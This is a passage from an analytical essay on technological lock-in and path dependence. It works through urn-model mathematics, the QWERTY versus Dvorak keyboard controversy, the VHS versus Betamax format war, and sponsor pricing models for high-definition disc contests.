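The approximation fails when the numbers are very small, but an exact calculation is possible if both competitors start with one unit. For a fitness ratio of r and β = 2, summing the waiting times gives the fitter competitor a chance of

2 × [y<sub>1</sub>/sinh y<sub>1</sub> − y<sub>2</sub>/sinh y<sub>2</sub> + y<sub>3</sub>/sinh y<sub>3</sub> − …], where y<sub>k</sub> = πk/√r.

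This equals one half when r = 1, as it should. A competitor that is 10 per cent fitter wins 55 per cent of the time, and one that is twice as fit wins 80 per cent. A competitor has to be nearly four times as fit to win 95 per cent of the time.

A lead of the same proportion is more decisive when the starting numbers are larger. If two equally fit competitors start with 2 units and 3 units at β = 2, the smaller one still wins about 20 per cent of the time. If they start with 20 and 30, its chance is about 0.7 per cent. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2005) proves that for any fixed minority share, the chance of a comeback falls exponentially as the starting total rises. A forecaster who knows only that one competitor has 60 per cent of the market therefore also needs to know how many separate choices that share represents.

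### Many small events or a few large ones

Arthur's model of competing technologies leads to the same conclusion by a different route. In the worked example, A locks in with a lead of 10 and B with a lead of 20. Raising the proportion of R-adopters, who naturally prefer A, from 50 to 55 per cent raises A's chance from 67 to about 98 per cent. The second figure comes from the standard formula for a biased walk. If p is the proportion of R-adopters and ρ is (1 − p)/p, A's chance is

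(1 − ρ<sup>20</sup>) / (1 − ρ<sup>30</sup>).

The effect of an unequal mix depends on how far away the barriers are. Weaker increasing returns delay lock-in whether or not the mix is equal, but they change the odds only when it is unequal.

| Payoff added by each adoption | Leads at which A and B lock in | A's chance with 50% R-adopters | With 51% | With 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 67% | 68% | 73% |
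| 0.1 | 10 and 20 | 67% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 100 and 200 | 67% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |

A steady advantage grows in proportion to the number of arrivals, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. With 55 per cent R-adopters and no barriers, A would on average be 10 ahead after 100 arrivals, and chance would typically move the result by about 10 either way. After 10,000 arrivals, A would on average be 1,000 ahead, and chance would typically move the result by only about 100. A small advantage is therefore enough when many small events accumulate before lock-in, but chance can easily outweigh it when a few large events decide the outcome.

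The advantage needed depends on the number of independent decisions, so the size of the market can be misleading. Suppose two video formats each have 10,000 users, with β = 2, and all further sales go through retail chains that choose a format for 100 customers at a time. The urn's probabilities depend only on the ratio between the competitors' sizes, so this contest behaves exactly like one in which each format starts with 100 users and gains them one by one. The better format needs an advantage of 14 per cent for a 95 per cent chance of winning, compared with 1.35 per cent if customers chose individually. Anything else that sways many adopters together, such as a court ruling or a factory fire, also counts as one event.

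## Typewriter keyboards: did an inferior layout win?

The QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row, is the most famous supposed case of lock-in to an inferior option. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the layout became dominant because the choices of typists and offices magnified a small early lead. His critics dispute both that the layout is inferior and that it won by accident.

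### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in October 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal arm, called a typebar, up against the underside of the paper. Typebars tended to jam when the typist struck them in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the printing point, so a jam could produce a string of repeated letters that nobody noticed until the typist raised the carriage. Sholes started with the keys in alphabetical order and spent six years rearranging them to reduce the jams. In March 1873 his backer, James Densmore, placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker E. Remington and Sons, whose mechanics finished the layout.

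The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David thinks there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Competitors were bringing out machines without typebars, which did not need a layout that prevented jams. Two successful ones, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used the "Ideal" keyboard. Its home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

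David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. He blames three features of the resulting system for the lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and knowing a layout was worth more to a typist if offices owned machines that used it.
- Economies of scale: each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, and each new QWERTY typist made the system cheaper for the next office.
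- Quasi-irreversible investment: typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply. It therefore paid manufacturers to adapt their machines to the typists.

David models the contest as a series of draws from an urn, with each draw representing a typist choosing which layout to learn. As in Arthur's model, the typists have different preferences and choose in random order, so nobody can predict at the start which layout will take over. David adds that expectations may have magnified QWERTY's small lead.

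David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He believed the better system was the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work.

### The trials of Dvorak's layout

Dvorak wanted typists' hands to alternate, because one finger can move into position while a finger on the other hand strikes a key. According to Shipman, he therefore put the vowels, which make up 40 per cent of typing, on the left, and the consonants that usually accompany them on the right.

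In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better than QWERTY. They reviewed the trials again for general readers in *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996. They could not find the Navy study, which Paul David and others had cited, in any of the major libraries they tried. They eventually got a copy from an organisation that promotes Dvorak's layout.

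In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. A group of 18 typists who practised on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent, from 29 words a minute to about 37.

The two groups may not have been comparable. The Dvorak typists were slow for people with above-average dexterity, so almost any training might have helped them. The report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group and does not explain how the Navy chose its members. It also compares the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but the QWERTY typists' average on the first four tests with their average on the last four, which leaves out some of their improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests by itself cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half, from nearly 16 words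 a minute to 8. The Dvorak group gained 24.

Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, and Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the 1944 experiment. Dvorak also owned the patent on his keyboard and had received at least $130,000 in research grants for his earlier keyboard studies. This conflict of interest doesn't prove that the results were wrong, but together with the experiment's loose design, it is a good reason to discount them.

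Dvorak's earlier evidence had similar faults. When only about 1,000 of his machines had been sold, Time reported that children at the University of Chicago's school were learning to type twice as fast on them. But Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Dvorak compared these children with pupils at ordinary high schools, who were of different ages and took different tests.

Strong ran a more careful trial in 1956 for the General Services Administration, the agency that handles purchasing for the US government. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speeds. They then kept practising on Dvorak while ten typists of matched skill practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

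With ten typists in each group, this trial could easily miss a difference of a few per cent. It is also better evidence about retraining than about the layouts, since the Dvorak typists had to overcome years of QWERTY habits that a beginner would not have. But an office considering a switch would have had to retrain typists like these.

Two later trials, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise in Reason, gave similar retraining times. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists had reached at most 97.6 per cent of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither trial had a group practising on QWERTY, so even the 2.6 per cent gain may have come from practice rather than the layout. By contrast, *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an account of Dvorak's claims, reports that the Navy typists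 regained their old speed after only 52 hours.

Ergonomic studies avoid the problem of old habits by estimating the speed of a fully trained typist. The three studies cited in *The Fable of the Keys* put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, according to Kay (2011) in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, obtained 5.4 per cent from a computer model of a skilled typist's hands and fingers. They used a model because training people to expert level on several layouts would have taken months.

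Their model also helps explain why the difference is so small. Leaving out spaces, Dvorak puts 67 per cent of keystrokes on the home row and QWERTY only 32 per cent. But QWERTY often puts consecutive letters under different hands, which speeds up typing and makes up for some of the time lost to longer reaches. Norman and Fisher also cite other researchers' estimates of the difference, one of 2.6 per cent and one of at most 11 per cent. Both estimates used keystroke times from QWERTY typists, which may not apply to another layout.

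The best estimate is therefore an advantage of about 2 to 6 per cent, although it comes mainly from models. No trial with a sound comparison group found that retrained typists ended up faster.

### Would a small gain justify switching?

Suppose retraining takes H hours, during which the typist does no useful work, and then raises typing speed by a fraction g. Each later hour of typing produces an extra g hours' worth of work at the old speed, so the typist makes up the lost output after H/g hours. The table uses H = 100, as most of the trials suggest.

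| Gain in speed | Typing needed to repay 100 hours of retraining | Typist working 2,000 hours a year | Typist working 500 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 133 hours | 17 working days | About 3 months |
| 10% | 1,000 hours | 6 months | 2 years |
| 5% | 2,000 hours | 1 year | 4 years |
| 2.5% | 4,000 hours | 2 years | 8 years |

These figures are too favorable to Dvorak, because they include the full gain from the moment retraining ends and leave out what typists would have gained from the same hours of practice on QWERTY. If Strong's result is right, the net gain is negative and the cost of retraining is never recovered.

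Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, it would return about 2,200 per cent a year, and employers with large typing pools would be unlikely to have turned it down. Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, similarly asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this reasoning circular because it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail since they would correct any failure.

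Which side is right depends on the size of the gain from Dvorak. David's 1985 article argued that employers have little reason to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. But few other offices had Dvorak machines, so a large employer that trained its typists on Dvorak could have kept most of the benefit. If the gain had been 75 per cent, it is very hard to explain why no such employer switched. If it had been 5 per cent, an employer whose typists stayed for less than a year would have lost money by retraining them. The failure to switch is therefore strong evidence against the Navy's figure, but it is compatible with Dvorak being slightly better.

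Kay observes that an advantage of even a few per cent would normally win a competitive market if nothing hindered adoption. Beginners could have learned Dvorak at no extra cost, but they would have had trouble finding work. In the urn model, a competitor with a hundredth of the leader's size needs to be 58 per cent fitter to draw level, even if the feedback strength is only 1.1. QWERTY's lead over Dvorak's 1,000 machines was more than a hundredfold. Typing speed is only a rough measure of fitness, but even weak positive feedback can keep out a latecomer that is 5 per cent better.

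### Quality and luck among the early typewriters

Dvorak's layout came too late to have affected the original competition between keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis also deny that QWERTY beat its early competitors by luck. In the usual story, Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use a Remington when he won a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, and his win established the machine's QWERTY layout. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found that such contests were common and that other people could touch-type. McGurrin won a contest in New York in August 1888 with 95.8 words a minute. In February 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

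This disproves the story about McGurrin, but it doesn't show that the best layout won. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the rival keyboards competed and "just couldn't surpass QWERTY". Yet Osborne's speed suggests that at least one other layout was about as good, even allowing for different test conditions. If several layouts were equally good, quality cannot explain why QWERTY survived rather than another. Bozzo (2009) makes the related point that the evidence against Dvorak's superiority does not refute path dependence. In Liebowitz and Margolis's own terms, QWERTY would be a harmless, first-degree case of path dependence.

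A few large decisions may also have mattered more than they do in David's urn model. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The QWERTY Keyboard Will Never Die*, Remington claimed in 1891 that more than 100,000 of its QWERTY machines were in use. Two years later it merged with several other large manufacturers, and the combined company adopted QWERTY as its standard. By then, a forecaster could have predicted with some confidence that QWERTY would win. The same forecast would have been much riskier in 1880, when about 5,000 machines were in use and the main competitors were only just appearing.

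### Would QWERTY win again?

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, bases his argument in *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins* on how typewriters jam. He argues that jamming depends on whether two keys' typebars are next to each other in the circular basket inside the machine, not on how close the keys are on the keyboard. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay 2013) reports repeated trials on an 1896 Remington, which confirmed that one typebar in between is enough to prevent a jam.

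The basket held 44 typebars, including those for numbers and punctuation marks, and some letters had to be neighbours. On the 1896 machine, 16 letters formed an unbroken run: QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK. Kay counted how often any two neighbours in this run occur together in *A Tale of Two Cities*, and then did the same for other layouts on the same machine.

| Layout | Neighbouring pairs in the novel | Average frequency |
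|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | Once every 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | Once every 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | Once every 14 words |

The run contains 15 pairs of neighbours out of 325 possible pairs of different letters. If the average word contains a little over three pairs of consecutive letters, 15 random pairs would appear about 20,000 times in a novel of this length. QWERTY's count of 158 is therefore almost certainly the result of design.

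Koichi and Motoko Yasuoka, researchers at Kyoto University, studied the records of early typewriter users and argued in 2011 that the layout developed instead from the advice of telegraph operators. According to Smithsonian magazine, they think the typewriter's mechanics didn't influence it. In American Morse code, operators could easily confuse Z with SE, and sometimes had to wait for the following letters to tell which it was, so it helped to have S close to both Z and E. The Yasuokas also reject the popular idea that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, because operators had to keep up with the sender.

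The telegraph may well explain the positions of some letters, but Kay's count makes it hard to believe that jamming had no influence at all. The typebars for E and R were not neighbours in the basket, which answers a common objection to the jamming theory, that the two letters are next to each other on the keyboard although they often occur together in English.

Arthur, Margolis and Vergne published comments on Kay's article. Margolis suggested repeating the count with French and German texts. Kay took up the suggestion and argues that the European versions follow the same rule. For example, Z sits between A and S in the basket of the English layout, and Y takes its place in the German one. Kay concludes that no other member of the QWERTY family would have done better in any of these countries. According to Kay, Arthur's comment described QWERTY as the focus of a proxy war over government's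 role in the economy. His Story Is Bunk (2013), a blog hostile to the idea of path dependence, quotes the comment as evidence that Arthur, unlike some of his allies, still treats market failure as central.

Kay's account would make QWERTY, the standard example of a historical accident, a predictable winner because it worked best when the market was forming. His evidence supports a weaker claim. On the 1896 machine, numbers and punctuation marks separated the typebars of the top letter row from one another. The nine letters of that row other than Q, which stood next to A, could have been in any of 362,880 orders without changing the count of 158. A rerun of history might well produce a layout that avoids jams, but the count does not imply that the layout would begin with QWERTY. Sholes went on designing layouts that he considered more efficient, and applied for a patent on one in 1889.

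Avoiding jams was an advantage only on machines with typebars, and some competing typewriters had none. To predict QWERTY's success in 1873, a forecaster would also have needed to know that machines with typebars would outsell the others and that touch-typing teachers would choose Remington's layout.

In his 2011 paper, Kay described QWERTY as a nearly optimal solution to a serious but temporary problem, and thought this supported David and Arthur. Two years later he used much the same findings to argue against the idea that the layout was an accident. Both readings are possible because a layout can win on merit and then outlast the problem it solved. David wrote in 1999 that a "historical accident" need not be unpredictable; it is enough that the people who made the choice gave little weight to the consequences that interest later observers. Sholes's choice fits this definition because he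 was trying to prevent jamming, not design a layout for computers. But in 1985 David had used an urn model to make the stronger claim that nobody could have predicted the winner, and Kay's findings do count against that.

### Lock-in in the laboratory

Experimenters can run a small artificial market many times, unlike the typewriter market, which formed only once. In Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), people repeatedly chose between two competing platforms, one of them inferior. Klein's *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (2009) quotes their finding that participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in 60 runs, even when it had a substantial head start. Klein takes this as further evidence that lock-in of this kind has no economic significance.

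The result shows that an early lead and network effects do not guarantee lock-in on a worse option. Sixty independent runs without a failure would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above about 5 per cent, but the evidence is weaker if the same people took part in several runs.

The result is harder to apply to keyboards. Laboratory participants don't have to spend 100 hours retraining before a new platform becomes useful, as a typist changing layouts might. They can also learn over repeated rounds which platform pays more, whereas few typists ever tried a second layout. The first person to leave a platform loses more in a larger group. If each other user adds one unit to a platform's value, that person gives up 9 units in a group of 10 and 999 in a group of 1,000. A few people in a small group can test a better platform together and draw the others after them, but typists in thousands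 of separate offices had no easy way to do this.

One of the platforms in Hossain and Morgan's experiment was also better than the other. If QWERTY and its early competitors were about equally good, a closer comparison would be an experiment that offers two equally good platforms and records whether the same one wins each time.

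## VHS and Betamax: luck, quality or strategy?

The contest between two home videocassette formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS (Video Home System), is much better documented than the years when QWERTY took the lead, for which typewriter makers left few figures. Betamax came first and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS then overtook it, and in 1988 Sony began making VHS recorders too. Betamax's early lead was therefore not enough to decide the outcome.

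Arthur attributes VHS's win to small early gains, made by chance, which increasing returns then amplified. Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS won because it could record for longer, which buyers valued more than any difference in picture quality. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, give most weight to the partners that JVC recruited. In their account, these alliances won VHS the early market, and positive feedback then turned that lead into dominance.

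### How Betamax lost its lead

Several companies had failed to sell video recorders to households before 1975. One of them, JVC's parent company Matsushita, blamed the failure of its AutoVision machine on the tape's thirty-minute limit. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with a paperback-sized cassette that held one hour.

Sony wanted other manufacturers to adopt its Betamax format. According to NYU Stern's case study *Betamax and VHS* (2002), Sony's chairman Akio Morita showed the machine to executives from Matsushita, JVC and the American company RCA seven months before the launch. But the design he offered them was already finished. JVC preferred to develop its own, and Konosuke Matsushita was unhappy that Sony had not consulted him.

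In April 1976, Sony, JVC and Matsushita met to compare their machines. JVC's worked in much the same way as Sony's, and the Sony team thought it was a copy. The main difference was JVC's larger cassette, which could record for two hours. When JVC launched VHS that September, customers had already bought more than 100,000 Betamax machines.

Serious competition between VHS and Betamax in the United States began in 1977. Sony let the television maker Zenith sell Betamax recorders under the Zenith name, so Matsushita approached RCA about a similar arrangement for VHS. By the time they met, Sony had announced a two-hour Betamax, which gained the extra hour by running the tape more slowly. RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game, which takes about three hours. Six weeks later, Matsushita had built one that recorded for four hours, also by slowing the tape. RCA put it on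 sale that summer for $1,000, and Zenith cut the price of its Betamax to $996. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States.

The table combines figures from Cusumano and colleagues, NYU Stern, and Liebowitz and Margolis.

| Date | Longest recording time | Sales and partners |
|---|---|---|
| April 1975 | Betamax 1 hour | Sony launches Betamax |
| September 1976 | Betamax 1 hour, VHS 2 | JVC launches VHS after more than 100,000 sales of Betamax |
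| Summer 1977 | Betamax 2 hours, VHS 4 | RCA sells VHS and Zenith sells Betamax, which still accounts for most of the year's world production |
| 1978 | | VHS overtakes Betamax worldwide |
| Mid-1979 | | VHS outsells Betamax by more than 2 to 1 in the United States |
| Early 1980s | Betamax 5 hours, VHS 8 | Video rental grows quickly |
| 1983 | | Betamax has about 25 per cent of the world market |
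| 1984 | | About 40 companies back VHS and a dozen back Betamax |
| 1988 | | Sony begins making VHS recorders |

Liebowitz and Margolis give Betamax's world share in 1983 as 12 per cent, but in the data of Cusumano and colleagues this is Sony's share alone, and other companies also made Betamax recorders.

Betamax lost the lead in 1978, but its sales kept rising until 1985 because the whole market was growing so fast. Customers worldwide had bought fewer than 10 million VHS and Betamax recorders by 1980, and the total passed 200 million over the next decade. NYU Stern attributes much of this growth to films on cassette. People had mostly used their first recorders to tape television programmes, but in the 1980s they increasingly rented or bought films. Video shops stocked the format that most of their customers owned, which gave new buyers another reason to choose VHS.

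### The case for luck

Liebowitz and Margolis quote Arthur's 1990 account. Arthur wrote that VHS and Betamax came out at about the same time with roughly equal market shares, which then fluctuated because of luck, outside circumstances and "corporate maneuvering". In his account, increasing returns eventually tilted the market towards VHS, and nobody could have predicted this at the outset. He added that if Betamax was technically superior, as some people claimed, the market had not chosen the best product. IIASA, the research institute in Austria where Arthur developed his theory, later described Betamax's superiority as a fact.

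Betamax went on sale 17 months before VHS, and about two years before it in the United States. Arthur's account leaves out the most surprising part of the story, that VHS came from behind.

In the urn model, a competitor with no units has no chance of winning the next customer if the feedback strength β is above zero. Taken literally, the model implies that VHS could not have gained any customers after its launch in September 1976. It did gain them, because at first its appeal did not depend on how many people already owned it. Someone who wants to record a programme and watch it the next day has little reason to care which format the neighbours use. Network effects became much more important when people began to rent films.

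This suggests a version of Arthur's explanation that fits the dates better, in which β starts close to zero and rises later. Suppose VHS is twice as attractive as Betamax for reasons unrelated to its following. While β is zero, VHS gets two thirds of new sales whatever the earlier totals are, so it eventually has twice as many users as Betamax. If film rental then raises β to 1, VHS has twice the fitness and twice the size, so it gets four fifths of new sales, a share that keeps rising as its following grows. Betamax led early, but it had lost that lead by the time the feedback became strong.

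Luck could still have decided which format was ahead when video rental took off. To judge how much luck mattered, a historian has to explain why VHS gained so quickly between 1976 and 1979.

### The case for recording time

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the only important technical difference between the formats was the size of the cassette. Slowing the tape lengthens the recording but makes the picture worse. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so it could record for longer at the same picture quality, or for the same time with a better picture by running the tape faster. Sony could copy any other improvement, but it could not match the larger cassette without abandoning the one its customers already owned.

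The evidence that buyers cared about playing time is fairly good. Before it chose VHS, RCA said publicly that a successful home recorder needed to record for at least two hours, which is enough for most films. A Zenith executive later said that the longer playing time had been very important, although he also thought RCA's machine was better styled. Price cuts cannot easily explain the change, because each side soon matched the other's.

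The evidence that Betamax had a better picture is weak. Liebowitz and Margolis cite Klopfenstein's review of the history, which reports that the magazine *Consumer Reports* compared the formats four times. It preferred the VHS picture twice and the Betamax picture once, and found no difference in the other test. NYU Stern says Betamax had a better picture at first, but describes the difference as short-lived.

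Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that VHS overtook Betamax in Europe and Japan as well as in the United States. If these contests had been independent, the repeated result would be strong evidence that VHS won on merit. The evidence is weaker because the contests involved many of the same manufacturers, so one company's decision to back VHS could affect several countries at once.

Recording time explains VHS's early lead better than its later growth. By the early 1980s, Betamax could record for five hours, long enough for almost any film or sports match. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that the market might have suffered no great harm by staying with Betamax. Yet during this period VHS went from a large majority of sales to nearly all of them. VHS's extra three hours of recording time seem unlikely to have caused this, but the growing choice of films on VHS easily could have.

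### The case for alliances

Sony had agreed on a common format with Matsushita and JVC for its earlier U-matic recorder, and had changed its design to get their support. It was less flexible with Betamax. Morita later admitted that Sony hadn't put enough effort into building a group of partners: "The other side, coming later, made a family."

According to NYU Stern's case study, which draws on Cusumano and colleagues, these partners helped VHS in several ways. Their support reassured buyers that VHS would last. They helped design the machines, so VHS improved faster while customers were still choosing between the formats. Some, especially Matsushita, also made enough recorders to cut their costs significantly.

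By 1984 manufacturers had good reason to join the winning side, so the size of the two groups that year is weak evidence of why VHS won. The groups were closer in size earlier. Liebowitz and Margolis list Toshiba, Sanyo and Zenith as Sony's partners, and Matsushita, Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and RCA as JVC's. They conclude that both sides promoted their formats about equally hard, and that Betamax did not lose because of marketing blunders or bad luck in marketing.

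The effect of the alliances is also hard to separate from that of recording time, because each influenced the other. RCA wanted a long-playing machine, which made VHS the natural choice, and Matsushita then built the four-hour model because RCA had asked for more than two hours. VHS had a real advantage by the end of 1977, even if neither the alliances nor recording time fully explains it.

That advantage came from very few decisions, made by a handful of executives at Sony who chose a small cassette and a handful at RCA who chose a format to sell. If Sony had picked the larger cassette in 1974, VHS would have lost its main selling point, and JVC might have found it much harder to recruit partners. VHS's victory might therefore have been fairly predictable from the two designs, even though the designs themselves could have turned out differently.

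### Separating network effects from price and quality

Two economists used American sales data to estimate how much of VHS's success came from network effects. One of them, Ohashi (2003), found in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986* that network effects played a significant role in the competition between the formats.

The method has a close link to the urn model. Peitz (2025), in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*, lists Ohashi's article among the studies in which a buyer's benefit depends on the logarithm of the size of the network. In the logit model, a standard model of consumer choice, the probability of choosing format i is proportional to e<sup>u<sub>i</sub></sup>, where u<sub>i</sub> is the format's average appeal. Suppose that

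u<sub>i</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> − αp<sub>i</sub> + β ln N<sub>i</sub>,

where q<sub>i</sub> is quality, p<sub>i</sub> is price, α is how much buyers dislike paying more, and N<sub>i</sub> is the number of past buyers. Then

e<sup>u<sub>i</sub></sup> = e<sup>q<sub>i</sub> − αp<sub>i</sub></sup> × N<sub>i</sub><sup>β</sup>.

This is the urn's rule, with fitness equal to e<sup>q<sub>i</sub> − αp<sub>i</sub></sup>. An economist with enough data on sales, prices and product features can therefore estimate the feedback strength. But a good product attracts many buyers, so unmeasured quality can look like a network effect.

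Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, studied the American market from 1981 to 1988. He modelled how consumers chose and how manufacturers set prices. He estimates that VHS's network advantage explains at least 70.3 to 86.8 per cent of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS to Betamax sales, depending on the year.

These percentages are shares of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS to Betamax sales, not shares of VHS's sales. If VHS outsells Betamax by 4 to 1, a network advantage that explains 70.3 per cent of the logarithm would by itself produce a ratio of about 2.7 to 1, and price, quality and everything else would multiply this by 1.5. At 86.8 per cent, the network advantage alone would produce a ratio of about 3.3 to 1, and the other factors would multiply it by 1.2.

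Park also found that in the early 1980s the network advantage came mainly from how fast VHS was expected to grow. This makes sense because Betamax had started earlier, and VHS's lead in machines already sold was smaller than its lead in new sales. Someone buying a recorder in 1981 would want to rent films for years, so the future number of VHS owners mattered more than the current one. *Fortune* similarly reported in 1985 that buyers who saw Betamax falling behind feared film distributors would abandon it.

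Neither study settles why VHS got ahead. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months of RCA's launch in 1977, but Ohashi's data begin in 1978 and Park's in 1981. Buyers may also have expected VHS to grow because it had a longer tape or more manufacturers behind it. If so, part of what Park measures as a network advantage began as an advantage in quality or alliances. His estimates are good evidence that feedback enlarged the lead, but they don't show whether it began with luck, quality or strategy.

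### Could Sony have reversed the result?

Both economists also used their models to estimate what would have happened if Sony had acted differently. Ohashi concludes that Betamax would probably have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively early in the contest. *Case study* (2018), an unsigned blog summary of his results, is a weak source but gives more detail. According to the summary, network effects were unimportant at first, and the contest was nearly decided by 1981–82. Sony could have won by accepting losses on its recorders between 1978 and 1981 to gain more users. Its move to more expensive models in 1983 came too late, even though buyers thought well of them.

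Park puts Sony's last opportunity later. In *Strategic maneuvering and standardization in the presence of network externalities* (2003), he reports that Sony pushed Betamax's sales in 1983 and again, much harder, in 1987, but both attempts interrupted VHS's progress only briefly. His simulations indicate that Sony could have reversed that progress if it had pushed as hard from 1983 as it did in 1987.

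*Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (2004) concludes that VHS never reached a critical mass that made its victory irreversible. The effort needed to bring Betamax back depended on how far behind it was and on what buyers expected. This agrees with Arthur's finding that the subsidy needed to undo a lock-in keeps growing, but it also means that a sponsor with enough money can sometimes pay that subsidy.

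These simulations are less certain than the estimates of what did happen, because they describe a price war that didn't take place. Their results depend heavily on how the VHS manufacturers would have responded. In 1977 each side had quickly matched the other's price cuts, and by 1983 the VHS group was larger and could spread its costs over more sales. If it had matched Sony's cuts again, Betamax would have needed a much larger subsidy to catch up.

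### Forecasts from 1976, 1979 and 1982

The three explanations differ most about what an informed observer could have predicted at the start.

| Explanation | September 1976 | Mid-1979 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, amplified by feedback | Either format could win, with Betamax the favourite if feedback is already strong | VHS is the favourite, but chance could still reverse its lead | VHS is almost certain to win |
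| Longer recording | VHS will win if buyers want to record whole films | VHS will win | VHS will win |
| Alliances, extended by feedback | The winner depends on which format the large manufacturers and American brands choose | VHS is a strong favourite | VHS will win unless Sony spends heavily to bring buyers back |

In 1976 the companies involved had access to the relevant technical facts. Sony's executives had watched the VHS machine working and knew that its tape lasted twice as long, but they still believed that buyers would prefer a compact cassette. RCA believed the opposite. An outside observer might reasonably have sided with RCA, since AutoVision had already failed with a short tape. But AutoVision's tape lasted only thirty minutes, while Betamax's lasted an hour, and Betamax was selling. The observer could have defended a forecast that gave VHS somewhat better than even odds, but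 not one that treated its victory as nearly certain.

By mid-1979 the winner was much easier to predict. VHS was outselling Betamax by more than 2 to 1 in the United States, Sony's two-hour machine had failed to stop it, and film rental was about to strengthen the feedback. An observer who believed any of the three explanations would have predicted that VHS would win. An observer who looked only at the number of machines in people's homes would have been less confident, because that number still included Betamax's early sales.

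In 1982 the main uncertainty was how much Sony would spend to recover. If Park's simulations are right, a forecaster needed to know Sony's plans as well as the state of the market. Sony's effort in 1983 was too small to change the result. It made a larger one in 1987, but by then film rental had made VHS too attractive for a single year's effort to change the result.

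## High-definition discs: can a strategist secure the early lead?

When high-definition discs went on sale in 2006, electronics companies had thirty years' experience of format contests, and economists had published models of them. A company that understands positive feedback can pay for an early lead instead of hoping for one. It might then be possible to predict the winner just by knowing which company is willing and able to pay the most.

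### Selling at a loss to win later

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) added owners, called sponsors, which can sell their technology below cost early on and recover the loss once it has become the standard.

The following example uses the pricing rules that *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) gives for this model. One group of buyers chooses between technologies A and B today, and an equally large group chooses tomorrow. A costs 10 to make in each period. B costs 13 today and 8 tomorrow, so A is cheaper overall, at 20 against 21. Tomorrow's buyers will pay up to 5 more for the technology that today's buyers chose, because it gives them a larger network. Tomorrow's costs differ by only 2, so whichever technology wins today will also win tomorrow.

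| Who has a sponsor | Lowest price for A today | Lowest price for B today | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 13 | A |
| Only A | 7 | 13 | A |
| Only B | 10 | 6 | B |
| Both | 7 | 6 | B |

Without sponsors, competing manufacturers sell both technologies at cost, and A wins. If only B has a sponsor, the sponsor knows that winning today will let it charge 15 tomorrow, which is A's cost of 10 plus 5 for the larger network. It would then earn 7 per buyer, so it can afford to lose up to 7 today. To win, it only has to charge slightly less than 10, losing 3 today to earn 7 tomorrow. B wins even though A costs less to make over the two periods.

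If both technologies have sponsors, A's sponsor can charge 13 tomorrow and earn 3, so it will not charge less than 7 today. B's sponsor will charge as little as 6. This matches Katz and Shapiro's general findings. The technology that is better today tends to win when neither has a sponsor, and the one that will be better tomorrow has the advantage when both do. If only one has a sponsor, that technology may win even if it is inferior.

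Chance plays no part in the example, so anyone who knows the costs and the sponsors can name the winner in every row. The evidence that people behave this way is mixed. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) reports a laboratory version in which buyers came close to the theory's predictions, but the results as a whole only partly supported the theory.

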